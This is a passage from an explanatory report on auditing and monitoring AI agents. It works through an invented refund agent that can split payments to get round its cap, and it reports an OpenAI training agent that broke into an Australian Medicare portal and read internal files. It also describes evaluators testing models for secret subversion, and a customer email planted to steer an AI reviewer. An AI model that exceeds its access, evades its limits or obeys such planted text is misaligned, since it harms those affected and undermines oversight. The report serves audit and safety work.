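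| Depth of judgement | The auditor decides each case again | Fixed comparisons, with judgement only on exceptions | Rules or an AI model's reading, with judgement only on alerts |
| Ability to prevent harm | Can prevent repetition after the report | Can prevent repetition sooner | Can stop a payment if the software holds it until someone responds |

Detection lag is the time between a wrong action and its discovery by someone able to respond. If a monitor raises an alert within a second but the supervisor doesn't read it until Monday, the lag lasts until Monday. With the quarterly sample, errors are on average 45 days old when the quarter ends, and the report takes another 30 days.

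The lag matters most when a fault keeps producing errors. If the bad update from the earlier example, which causes 200 wrong decisions a month, came on the first day of a quarter, it would have caused about 800 by the time the auditor reported four months later. His sample of 60 would have only a 45% chance of including one. With the monitor described earlier, alerts would rise from about 98 to 134 a week, which is more than chance would normally explain. The supervisor could notice this rise after a week, when the update would have caused about 47 wrong decisions, even if she had not recognised any single alert as an error.

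A company can mislead people by advertising its coverage without saying what it tests. Crowe presents testing whole populations as a way to rely less on sampling, and recommends it for high-volume tests with clear criteria and structured data. The refund agent's work only partly fits that description. Software can check whether an order was too old to refund, but it has much more trouble deciding whether a customer dropped the headphones or received them broken.

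Suppose that 8 of the agent's 20 monthly errors break a rule that software can check and the other 12 require judgement. An automated test of all 20,000 cases could find only those 8. The auditor could truthfully report testing every case, and a board member might wrongly conclude that the agent had made only 8 errors.

He would do better to let software check the dates and spend his own time on the cases that need judgement. If the 12 errors are all among 1,000 claims about damaged goods, reading 200 of those claims gives him a 93% chance of finding at least one, compared with 11% if he spreads the 200 readings over all 20,000 cases. Reading 200 claims would take about 33 hours. His result would apply only to claims about damaged goods, and he would have to know in advance to check that group.

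None of these methods prevents an error just by finding it. At PocketOS, a monitor would have helped only if it could block or delay the deletion. Sampling can still prevent later errors if the auditor finds their cause. For example, an outdated returns policy in the agent's folder might cause dozens of wrong refusals, and the auditor could trace them to the policy after finding just one.

### What monitoring misses

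An automated monitor reads records, so it misses anything the agent does that isn't recorded. For example, the refund agent might discover a tool for issuing $50 vouchers that the IT department connected for another purpose and never included in the traces. Neither a monitor that reads the traces nor an audit sample drawn from them would detect the vouchers.

To find unlogged acts, an auditor has to start from a record other than the agent's traces. He could take the list of vouchers from the voucher system and look for the case that justifies each one. A voucher without a case would mean that the traces are incomplete. He should also work in the opposite direction, from the traces to the bank's records, to check that the payments the agent recorded happened.

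A monitor also misses errors that nobody has defined. For example, the agent might treat requests in poor English as suspicious. Suppose 200 customers a month write such requests and the agent refuses 30% of them, when it would refuse 25% if it judged their claims fairly. That makes 10 unfair refusals, half of the agent's monthly errors. Each refusal would come with a plausible reason, and these customers might find it hard to complain.

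A sample of 60 would probably not reveal the pattern either, since on average it would contain fewer than one of these customers. But an auditor who reads cases and talks to customers may suspect it, and can then ask for a comparison of refusal rates across all 20,000 cases. Chance could explain the 10 extra refusals after one month, but probably not the 40 after four months. The manager could then add the comparison to her monitor, though the monitor would not have helped anyone think of it.

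### Discovery and disclosure in the Medicare case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI did not notice for almost eight weeks and, after noticing, waited another four weeks to tell the Australian government.

The agent was an experimental model in internal training, without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent had trouble getting the figures. It found a way to run commands on the server of a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and used it to read internal files. OpenAI's review found no evidence that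 the agent had opened anyone's medical records.

The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The dates are in Australian time, and it was still 18 June in California when the agent entered the portal.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
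| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | By this date, the prime minister's office knows | 92 |
| 24 September | The breach becomes public | 97 |

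OpenAI therefore took about 54 days to detect the incident. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, which may be the same moment in American time. Services Australia took even longer to find out, because its own systems never issued an alert. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine that failure as well as OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

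OpenAI found the breach by searching old records. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company began reviewing what other agents had done during training and evaluation. The review covered billions of runs. An ordinary audit sample would almost certainly have missed the breach, since even a random sample of a million runs out of a billion would have had only a 0.1% chance of including any particular run. But complete coverage does not guarantee prompt discovery. The evidence had been in OpenAI's records since June, and nobody found it until the company looked for that kind of behaviour.

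Reviewing data afterwards on this scale is expensive. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* reports that OpenAI is using AI to search 50 petabytes of data, in a continuing review that costs more than $500,000 a day. OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations by the time of the report. A smaller company could not afford such a search and would have to rely on detecting problems as they happened.

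OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have detected the agent's activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. This is plausible because the company now knows what to look for, but it is OpenAI's own claim. OpenAI has also cut off live internet access in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead. This measure is stronger because it can work even if nobody reads an alert.

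Monitoring technology did not cause the 29-day delay between documentation and notification. OpenAI then emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and Services Australia's staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The email also wrongly said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to OpenAI's later account. In that account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have handled its response better.

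OpenAI's later assurances make it easy to confuse the lag in detecting a breach with the lag in disclosing it. Infobae reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now watches its models in real time during tests. He said this had allowed OpenAI to tell the state of New South Wales about another case of improper access within 48 hours. But the New South Wales breach that OpenAI had announced the Friday before the hearing also dated from June. If Kwon meant that breach, the 48 hours must have started when OpenAI discovered it, so they are evidence of faster disclosure but don't show how quickly OpenAI detects a breach.

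According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, OpenAI has also set itself deadlines for making incidents public: six business days for cases that are ready for disclosure and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. More complex cases may take longer, particularly if they involve outside organisations, as the Medicare breach did. The deadlines apply only once someone has flagged an incident, so they don't cover the weeks when it goes unnoticed.

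The same is true of the Australian government's plan to make companies report immediately when a model acts out of control. Such a rule could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54. It could also give a company a reason to search its records less thoroughly, since it would have to report only what it found.

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret for a related reason. Dave Orr, the head of safeguards at Anthropic, told the same hearing that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. Anthropic may well be right, but to judge the claim, an outsider would need to know what it searched for, which records it left out and how often its search finds a breach planted as a test.

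## The AI auditor inside the organisation

An internal auditor can get evidence that an outsider lacks, because he works for the organisation and can read its records, question its staff and plant test cases. At the retailer, he reports to the audit committee, the directors who oversee audit on the board's behalf. They want to know whether the refund manager's supervision would catch the agent's wrong decisions.

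Many companies may not have run such an audit yet. The IIA's notice for a June webinar, *Agentic AI* (2026), encourages auditors to start thinking about agents even if their audit plan for the year doesn't cover agents. The audit described here therefore applies ordinary audit methods to the invented refund agent, and its results are also invented.

### Inventory, risk and scope

The auditor starts with the company's inventory of agents. Wolters Kluwer's *AI governance auditing explained* (2026) recommends having such an inventory and naming someone accountable for each system. The auditor checks that the refund agent's entry gives the right owner, model version and permissions. To find agents with no entry, he compares the inventory with software invoices and with the list of accounts that can make payments.

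He then ranks the agents by the harm they could do. The refund agent can pay out $67,000 a day, so it ranks above an agent that sorts email. The ranking affects how soon he reviews each agent again. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), auditors typically review high-risk areas every year and low-risk ones every two to three years. On that schedule, an email agent that gained permission to make payments could go up to three years without a review, so a change in permissions should trigger a new ranking.

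Next he sets the scope. He will examine all decisions from April to June, including refusals, as well as the monitor, the manager's reviews and IT's control of permissions. Because the retailer changed the agent's model in June, he will test the two versions separately. He will exclude the courier's systems and say so in his report.

Kale (2026), in *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance*, expects most organisations that use agents to have some controls already, such as human approval of high-impact actions, logs and access rules. The auditor will probably find these at the retailer and has to test whether they work. *AgentLens* (2026), a paper on auditing agents' security before launch, assumes that the auditor has the code, instructions, tool definitions and permission settings, and can run the agent in a test environment with its normal defences. The retailer's auditor needs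 the same material and a similar test environment. He should take the material directly from the systems that hold it, since the refund manager's copies may be out of date. He also watches clerks handle real alerts, because the written procedures may not match what the clerks do.

### Comparing access with the mandate

The auditor asks IT which permissions the systems enforce for the agent. These include any that the agent inherits from a group of accounts or could gain by using a password it can access, as the agent at PocketOS did. The auditor then uses a test copy of the agent's account to try each action, including the forbidden ones.

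| Action | Written mandate | Setting in the system | Result of the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders and deliveries | Allowed | Allowed | Works |
| Refund $101 in one payment | Needs a clerk's approval | Blocked | Blocked |
| Refund $120 in two payments of $60 | Needs a clerk's approval | No rule | Works |
| Change a customer's bank details | Forbidden | Blocked | Blocked |
| Issue a $50 voucher | Not mentioned | Allowed | Works |

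The $100 refund cap applies to each payment, but the manager meant it to apply to each order. Comparing the written limit with the setting would not reveal this, because both are $100. The auditor searches the payment records for orders with several refunds to see whether the agent has ever split a refund into smaller payments. He reports the gap even if it hasn't.

A mismatch may mean that the mandate is too narrow, rather than that the agent has too much access. If customers like vouchers, the manager may prefer to add them to the mandate with a limit. That is her decision, and the auditor only has to report that nobody has decided whether the agent may issue them.

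*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes similar checks inside AI companies, such as testing whether agents can obtain credentials or data that their tasks do not require. It notes that Anthropic runs only some of its internal agents in sandboxes, closed environments that limit what software can reach. An auditor at Anthropic could ask whether the agents outside sandboxes are less dangerous than those inside.

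### Reconciling traces with payments

To find refunds missing from the traces, the auditor gets the bank's list of April refunds and matches each one to a trace by order number, amount and time.

The agent's traces show 13,000 refunds, and the bank's list shows 13,041. The auditor can match 12,994 of them, which leaves 6 traces without a payment and 47 payments without a trace. In those 6 cases, the bank rejected the refund after the agent had told the customer that the money was on its way. Of the 47 payments, 38 are duplicates. The bank was slow to reply, so the payment software sent the request again, and the trace recorded only one of the two requests. The other 9 came from a script that IT runs through the agent's account.

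The duplicates averaged $60 each and cost the retailer $2,280 in April. They are not among the agent's 20 wrong decisions, because the agent decided those cases correctly and the payment software caused the duplicates. The 9 payments from the script cost little, but they show that the account name in a trace does not prove that the agent acted.

This test finds only unlogged payments. To check whether the agent read customer records without logging it, the auditor would have to compare the traces with the order system's own access log.

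The auditor also has to know that nobody has altered the traces. Agarwal and colleagues want agents to keep tamper-evident logs. Such a log can store with each entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later edits an entry, the code stored with the next entry no longer matches. The codes cannot reveal an action that the software never recorded, such as the duplicate payments, so he still needs the bank's list.

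### Repeating the same cases

A trace shows what the agent decided on one run. To learn how much its decisions vary, the auditor runs 40 past cases 25 times each in the test environment, with payments switched off. He gives the agent the records as they stood on the original date, because otherwise an order that was 20 days old in April would be too old for a refund by July.

In 33 of the 40 cases the agent makes the same decision every time. In the other seven it varies. It pays one claim for a cracked blender in 15 runs and refuses it in 10. The chance that two customers with this claim would get different answers is:

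2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

Consistent decisions can still be wrong. In two of the 33 stable cases, the agent refuses a valid claim all 25 times because it relies on an outdated policy. These errors are easier to fix than the blender case because the manager can remove the policy and rerun the cases. For the blender, she might tell the agent to escalate claims about cracks.

Some variation is acceptable because clerks disagree too. The auditor could give the same 40 cases to several clerks and compare. But he can't use the results to estimate the agent's overall error rate, because he deliberately picked some difficult cases.

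An auditor can also use repeated runs to test for unfair treatment. The auditor writes the same claim in fluent and in poor English, and runs each version 25 times. The agent pays the fluent version 20 times and the other 12 times. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 4% of the time. This is a good reason to investigate further, but the auditor should test more claims before calling it a pattern.

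### Planting known errors

The last test measures how well the monitor and the refund manager catch errors. The auditor writes 25 wrong payments and 25 wrong refusals, modelled on errors from real cases. Over a month, a technician adds the traces of these decisions to those the monitor normally receives and makes sure that they trigger no payments. The manager knows that a test is under way but not which cases are invented.

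The monitor flags 45 of the 50 planted errors, or 90%. With only 50 cases, its true catch rate could easily be higher or lower. The usual 95% interval runs from about 78% to 97%. A monitor with a true rate at the lower end would catch 45 or more only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper end would catch 45 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. If the planted errors are typical, the monitor would miss between about one and four of the agent's 20 monthly errors. Planting 200 errors and catching 180 would narrow the interval to between 85% and 94%.

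The monitor caught all 25 wrong payments but only 20 of the 25 wrong refusals. Its catch rate for refusals is 80%, with an interval from about 59% to 93%. The auditor reports this rate separately from the total because those misses harm the customers who were wrongly refused.

He also has to count false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every case would catch all 50 errors and be useless.

The 45 flagged cases reach the manager among her ordinary alerts, and she corrects 27 of them. Together, she and the monitor stop 27 of 50 errors, or 54%, with an interval from about 39% to 68%. Reporting only the monitor's 90% would mislead the committee. The remedy depends on where the errors got through, because a better monitor could stop at most the five it missed, while giving the manager fewer alerts or more help might stop some of the 18 that she left uncorrected.

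The result may slightly understate how well supervision works, because the planted customers do not exist and cannot complain. Complaints from real customers would alert the manager to some of the wrong refusals.

### Reporting and follow-up

The auditor shows a draft to the refund manager, who can correct facts but cannot change his conclusions. For each finding, he states what should happen, what does happen, why, and what harm could follow. On split refunds, for example, he would write that a clerk should approve any refund above $100 on one order, but that the payment system checks each payment separately, so the agent could exceed its authority by splitting a larger refund into smaller payments.

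The committee needs to know which findings matter most. The auditor might put the manager's missed alerts first, because they affect every kind of error, and the duplicate payments lower, because IT can fix them in a week. Management replies to each finding with a remedy, a named person and a date. If the manager decides to leave a problem unfixed, the committee should hear about it, since it may disagree.

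When the dates have passed, the auditor repeats the tests. He tries two payments of $60 again, reconciles another month's refunds and plants a new set of errors. A message from IT saying the cap is fixed is not enough, because the fix may cover the main payment route but leave another open.

### Internal audit at frontier AI companies

The companies that develop the most capable models need internal audit to cover more than the agents used in their own offices. Gomez and colleagues, who work with the AI Governance Taskforce at the London organisation Arcadia Impact, argue that AI developers have bought security certificates and outside tests of particular models, but that there is little evidence of assurance over how the companies govern themselves. Their December 2025 paper sets out the choices a company would face in creating an audit function and distinguishes three levels at which auditors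 could work.

| Level | What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards block harmful output | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring and response to incidents | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides on releases, and what reaches the board | Slowly | Low | Low |

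Each level of audit misses some problems. Tests of a model don't show whether someone could steal it. An audit of the surrounding systems can show that the company would detect an attempt to get round its safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed. A governance audit can find good procedures in a company whose technical controls are failing. Equifax, the credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

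The retailer's audit also covers these levels. The repeated runs test the model's behaviour, the access test and reconciliation check the systems around it, and the question of who may raise the refund limit is about governance.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff internal audit: employees, an outside provider, or a mixture in which the company's own chief audit executive brings in specialists. Employees know the company and can examine its secrets without sending them elsewhere, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outside provider looks more independent and can start quickly, but it needs access to sensitive material, and its independence suffers if it also sells consulting to the company. Companies can switch later. The British bank Monzo moved from a fully outsourced function to a largely internal one between 2018 and 2024.

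The paper favours a mixture of staff, which its comparison table rates as low-risk on everything except information security. But the table leaves out coordination, which the text describes as the main drawback of mixing staff. Including it would make the mixture look less attractive.

Deciding how often to audit is also difficult. Annual audits are normal in other industries, but the paper cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would be about three releases behind by the time of the next audit. More frequent audits take up more of the time of the safety staff whose work they examine. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual reviews for governance, quarterly or half-yearly reviews for the riskiest areas or after an incident, rapid reviews of six to eight weeks for surprises, and continuous auditing for technical systems.

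Auditors also need access to information, which the paper sorts into four types. Policies and organisation charts carry little risk, but they show only what the company intends. System documents and procedures show how the company designed its controls, but they could also help an attacker. Auditors can use interviews and incident records to find out whether staff follow the procedures. Technical material, such as logs and the model itself, gives the most direct evidence and would do the most damage if it leaked. A company could let auditors see this material only in a secure room or during monitored sessions. If it refuses access altogether, the auditors should say they can offer only limited assurance.

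The paper is a design analysis based on professional standards, earlier research and examples from other industries. Gomez and colleagues did not test any of the options in a company, and the ratings in their tables are judgements, so the paper is more useful as a list of decisions than as evidence for any one answer.

### What credentials and certificates prove

The retailer's auditor needs to understand refunds, audit methods and AI, and few people are strong in all three. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, sells an AI credential called Advanced in AI Audit. According to ISACA's *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*, candidates must already hold an audit or accounting qualification from ISACA's list, and most of the accounting qualifications count only for people who work in IT audit or advice.

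The exam has 90 questions. ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* gives 46% of the weight to AI operations, 33% to governance and risk, and 21% to audit tools and techniques. Candidates should be able to evaluate access management, ownership of AI risks and the effectiveness of controls, all of which the refund audit involves. The outline does not mention agents by name. Holders must keep their original qualification active and complete 10 hours of AI training a year, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*.

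ISACA does not list experience of auditing an AI system among the credential's requirements, so the credential is decent evidence that an experienced auditor has studied AI, but weaker evidence that the auditor could run a planted-error test. ISACA, which also sells the exam and the courses for it, calls the credential the "first and only" advanced one of its kind in *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*.

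An organisation can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. ISO/IEC (2025) defines an AI management system as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies, objectives and processes for providing, developing or using AI. The certificate applies to the organisation, not to a person or a product. It can also cover a single department, according to AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, so the retailer could hold one for its marketing department while the refund agent remained outside the certificate's scope.

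Even a certificate that included the refund desk would reveal little about the agent's error rate. According to the same FAQ, no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep performance consistent when a company retrains or replaces a model, as the retailer did in its June upgrade.

ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, applies to the firms that issue these certificates. India's accreditation board, which checks such firms, sets out its clauses in NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). An auditor must have:

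- at least four years of full-time practical experience in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI systems;
- at least 24 hours of training in auditing AI management systems;
- recent experience of ten audit days or three audits of management systems.

If a client withholds information, the certifier must decide whether it can still do an adequate audit, and refuse to proceed if it can't. The certificate must state that the client may not use it to label products or services. A certificate lasts three years, with a check at least once a year between full audits.

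These rules are stricter about experience than ISACA's, but for up to two years after the year of publication, a team leader can substitute experience of information security audits for the required experience of AI audits. A certifier could therefore send a team leader who had never audited an AI management system.

BSI, the British standards body, presented the new standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also sells certification under ISO/IEC 42001, so it benefits if buyers distrust its less regulated competitors. The concern is still reasonable, because buyers cannot easily judge how careful a certifier is.

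### When auditors help to design controls

The refund manager would save money by asking the auditor for help before launch. The auditor might notice in ten minutes that the agent could split payments, and IT could then fix the cap. But if the auditor chooses the new cap himself, he will later have to audit his own decision.

The rules for certifiers let an auditor point out a chance for improvement but forbid recommending a specific solution. Under these rules, the retailer's auditor could say that two small payments get round the cap and leave the manager to decide between a limit per order and a limit per customer. Internal auditors have more freedom, because giving advice is part of their job, but he would protect his independence by following the same restriction.

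An auditor who helped design a system should wait for a time before auditing it. Certifiers commonly wait two years before auditing a management system on which they consulted. Gomez and colleagues also want a cooling-off period for AI company staff who move into audit from technical or safety teams. This is awkward because many of the people who understand the systems work on those teams. A small retailer with only one auditor has the same problem. It could hire an outsider for that audit, or at least tell the committee what the auditor had helped to design.

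### When auditors use agents

Internal auditors increasingly use AI themselves. The IIA's *Internal Audit Upskilling for Critical AI Capabilities* reports a survey by its research foundation and Optro, which sells audit software. In planning, 35% of audit functions used AI extensively and 33% occasionally. In fieldwork, where auditors collect and test evidence, the figures were 19% and 39%.

John Romano of the accounting firm Baker Tilly told the IIA that some audit teams have begun to use agents for basic audit tests. An agent can compare invoices with purchase orders, check the signatures and write a summary. His firm uses one to request documents from managers and ask again if the reply is incomplete. In the IIA's *CAE Bulletin* (2026), the firm RSM claims that agents can draft complex audit documents in minutes instead of days, but adds that experienced auditors must check the drafts.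 Both firms sell audit services, and neither account gives an error rate.

What auditors can claim depends on how thoroughly they check the agent's work. Suppose the retailer's auditor has an agent read 1,000 claims about damaged goods, and it flags 30 as wrongly decided. He reads those 30 and a random 60 of the other 970, and finds no further errors. At 95% confidence, as many as 4.9% of the 970, or about 47 claims, could still contain an error that the agent missed. He should report what he checked himself and not claim to have audited all 1,000.

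Like the monitor, the auditor's agent may make the same mistakes as the refund agent if both agents use the same model. The auditor can plant such mistakes to test whether his agent catches them. The traces are another danger because they contain text that customers wrote. A dishonest customer could write an email telling any AI system that reads it to approve the claim.

The IIA's *AI Prompting for Internal Auditors* requires auditors to follow their organisation's own rules on approved tools and data. The retailer's audit agent therefore needs an inventory entry, a mandate and an owner, like any other agent. It should be able to read records but not change them. Gomez and colleagues cite a warning that automated audit tools could lead to an "infinite regress", since each tool needs another check. The retailer can end the regress by having a person outside internal audit test the audit agent.

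## Outside auditors and evaluators placed inside AI companies

An internal auditor can see most of the evidence, but the organisation he examines pays his salary, so outsiders may want an opinion from someone it doesn't employ, particularly if the company's models could harm the public. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made agreements for outside assessors to work inside the companies. An assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's is called an embedded evaluator.

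### Audits against a standard and open-ended evaluations

Suppose the retailer hires an outside firm to audit its refund agent against a fixed standard. They agree on the requirements beforehand, for example that a clerk approves every payment above $100. The firm tests each requirement and reports whether the retailer met it. Another competent firm should reach the same result, and the retailer can compare results from year to year. But the conclusion covers only what the standard mentions, so the refund agent would pass even though it can avoid the approval rule by splitting a large refund into payments of $100 or less.

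In an open-ended evaluation, the firm would start from a question, such as how the agent could do serious harm, and choose its tests as it learned more. It might well find the split payments. It could then report that the agent can exceed its authority, or that the retailer's argument that the agent is safe has a gap. But it could not rule out other faults, and a second firm might look elsewhere and find different ones. Readers of such a report need to know where the evaluators looked, how long they had and what the company kept from them.

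Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, mostly does open-ended work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI systems automating research. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a survey with too small a sample and poorly framed questions. This does not show that the conclusion was false. An auditor with a checklist might have confirmed only that Anthropic had published the report and covered the required topics.

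METR has been careful with the word "audit". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as piloting "informal pre-deployment evaluation procedures", without the formal arrangements and access commitments METR thought necessary. Its staff have since contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report*. An auditor could use such a standard to check whether an evaluation was conducted properly, though nobody has a comparable checklist for whether a model is safe.

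### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators in a 12 September essay that urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly. On 15 October the company announced that six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

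*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, gives more of the terms. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks (the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). It withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak it. However, it says it generally tries to share details of the architecture when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. The team has signed binding agreements, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see its material.

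Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. If the retailer had similar terms with an outside assessor, it could redact its fraud-detection rules but could not suppress a finding that the agent refuses valid claims.

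METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report |
| Second | More information | Needs no approval, but Anthropic can require redactions that the evaluator may publicly dispute | None named in the announcement |
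| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Starting a new evaluator at a lower level of access lets the company check that the evaluator handles secrets well. It also gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish the current review, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards.

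A day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers should allow assessors private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR also wrote in October that assessors would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That would include the company's training code, which normally defines a model's architecture, so Anthropic would find it hard to provide all of its training code while withholding the architecture.

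METR had already published a framework in July for investigating incidents in which an agent acts against its developers' wishes. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, the framework calls for reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. An outside tester with access only to the finished model could not do any of these things.

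### Who pays the assessor

The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic announced on 18 September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that Faculty would evaluate its models, try to make them misbehave and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other AI developers.

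In that announcement, Anthropic described embedded evaluators as people with access comparable to an employee's. By 15 October, only METR had that level of access. Anthropic said then that its other partnerships were at an early stage and had more limited access and publication rights.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. It said it did so because the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture has a second reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because in December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell AI projects built around Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude.

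More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. They asked that organisations that embed evaluators not accept payment that depends on their findings, not be owned or governed by the leading AI companies, and "not have other significant commercial business with them". Accenture appears to fail the last condition. Similarly strict US securities rules would bar an accounting firm from auditing a listed company with which it had a joint business like this.

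The fee may be a less serious conflict than the joint business group. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, and losing it would not threaten the firm. But a damning report on Claude would hurt a product that Accenture's own consultants are selling.

METR does not accept payment for its assessments, though companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access to models and free use of them, as METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.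 This reply covers Anthropic and its executives but not its investors or other employees, so it answers only part of Sacks's criticism. The criticism would be easier to judge if METR's critics identified a finding that those ties had softened. The review in May gives some evidence against the criticism.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose who assesses them. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but in the United States a public regulator inspects the firms that audit listed companies and can ban them. Nobody inspects embedded evaluators in this way. An evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access, and the company could decline to invite the same people back if it disliked their report.

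### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November the company announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on what each evaluation needs, assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems.

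Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subversion.
- Demanding tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

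This arrangement combines both kinds of examination, because OpenAI has fixed the claims but Apollo has to work out how to test them. A single counterexample would refute the third claim. Finding none would support it only as far as Apollo could search, and a breach like the one at Medicare can sit in a company's records for weeks before anyone looks for it. The fourth claim matters to the third because the absence of alerts proves little if OpenAI's monitors would miss subversive reasoning.

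Apollo will publish two reports and list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish a finding based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the finding or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can still report the refusal.

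OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, or for security or intellectual property reasons, and it selects the employees Apollo may interview. Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will have "deep access", which neither company defines. OpenAI admitted in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed. Mother Jones reports these limits and concludes that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of it. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms it reports come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

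Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises OpenAI, welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a White House accord and did not mention the pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to wider access.

Companies can reasonably give assessors only what they need, since each additional person with access to a secret can leak it or have it stolen. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for models that were already public, and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But need is hard to define in an open-ended evaluation, because assessors discover what they need to see as they go. OpenAI's terms suit Apollo's four claims better than they would suit a search for problems that nobody at OpenAI has thought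 of.

### What evaluators may publish

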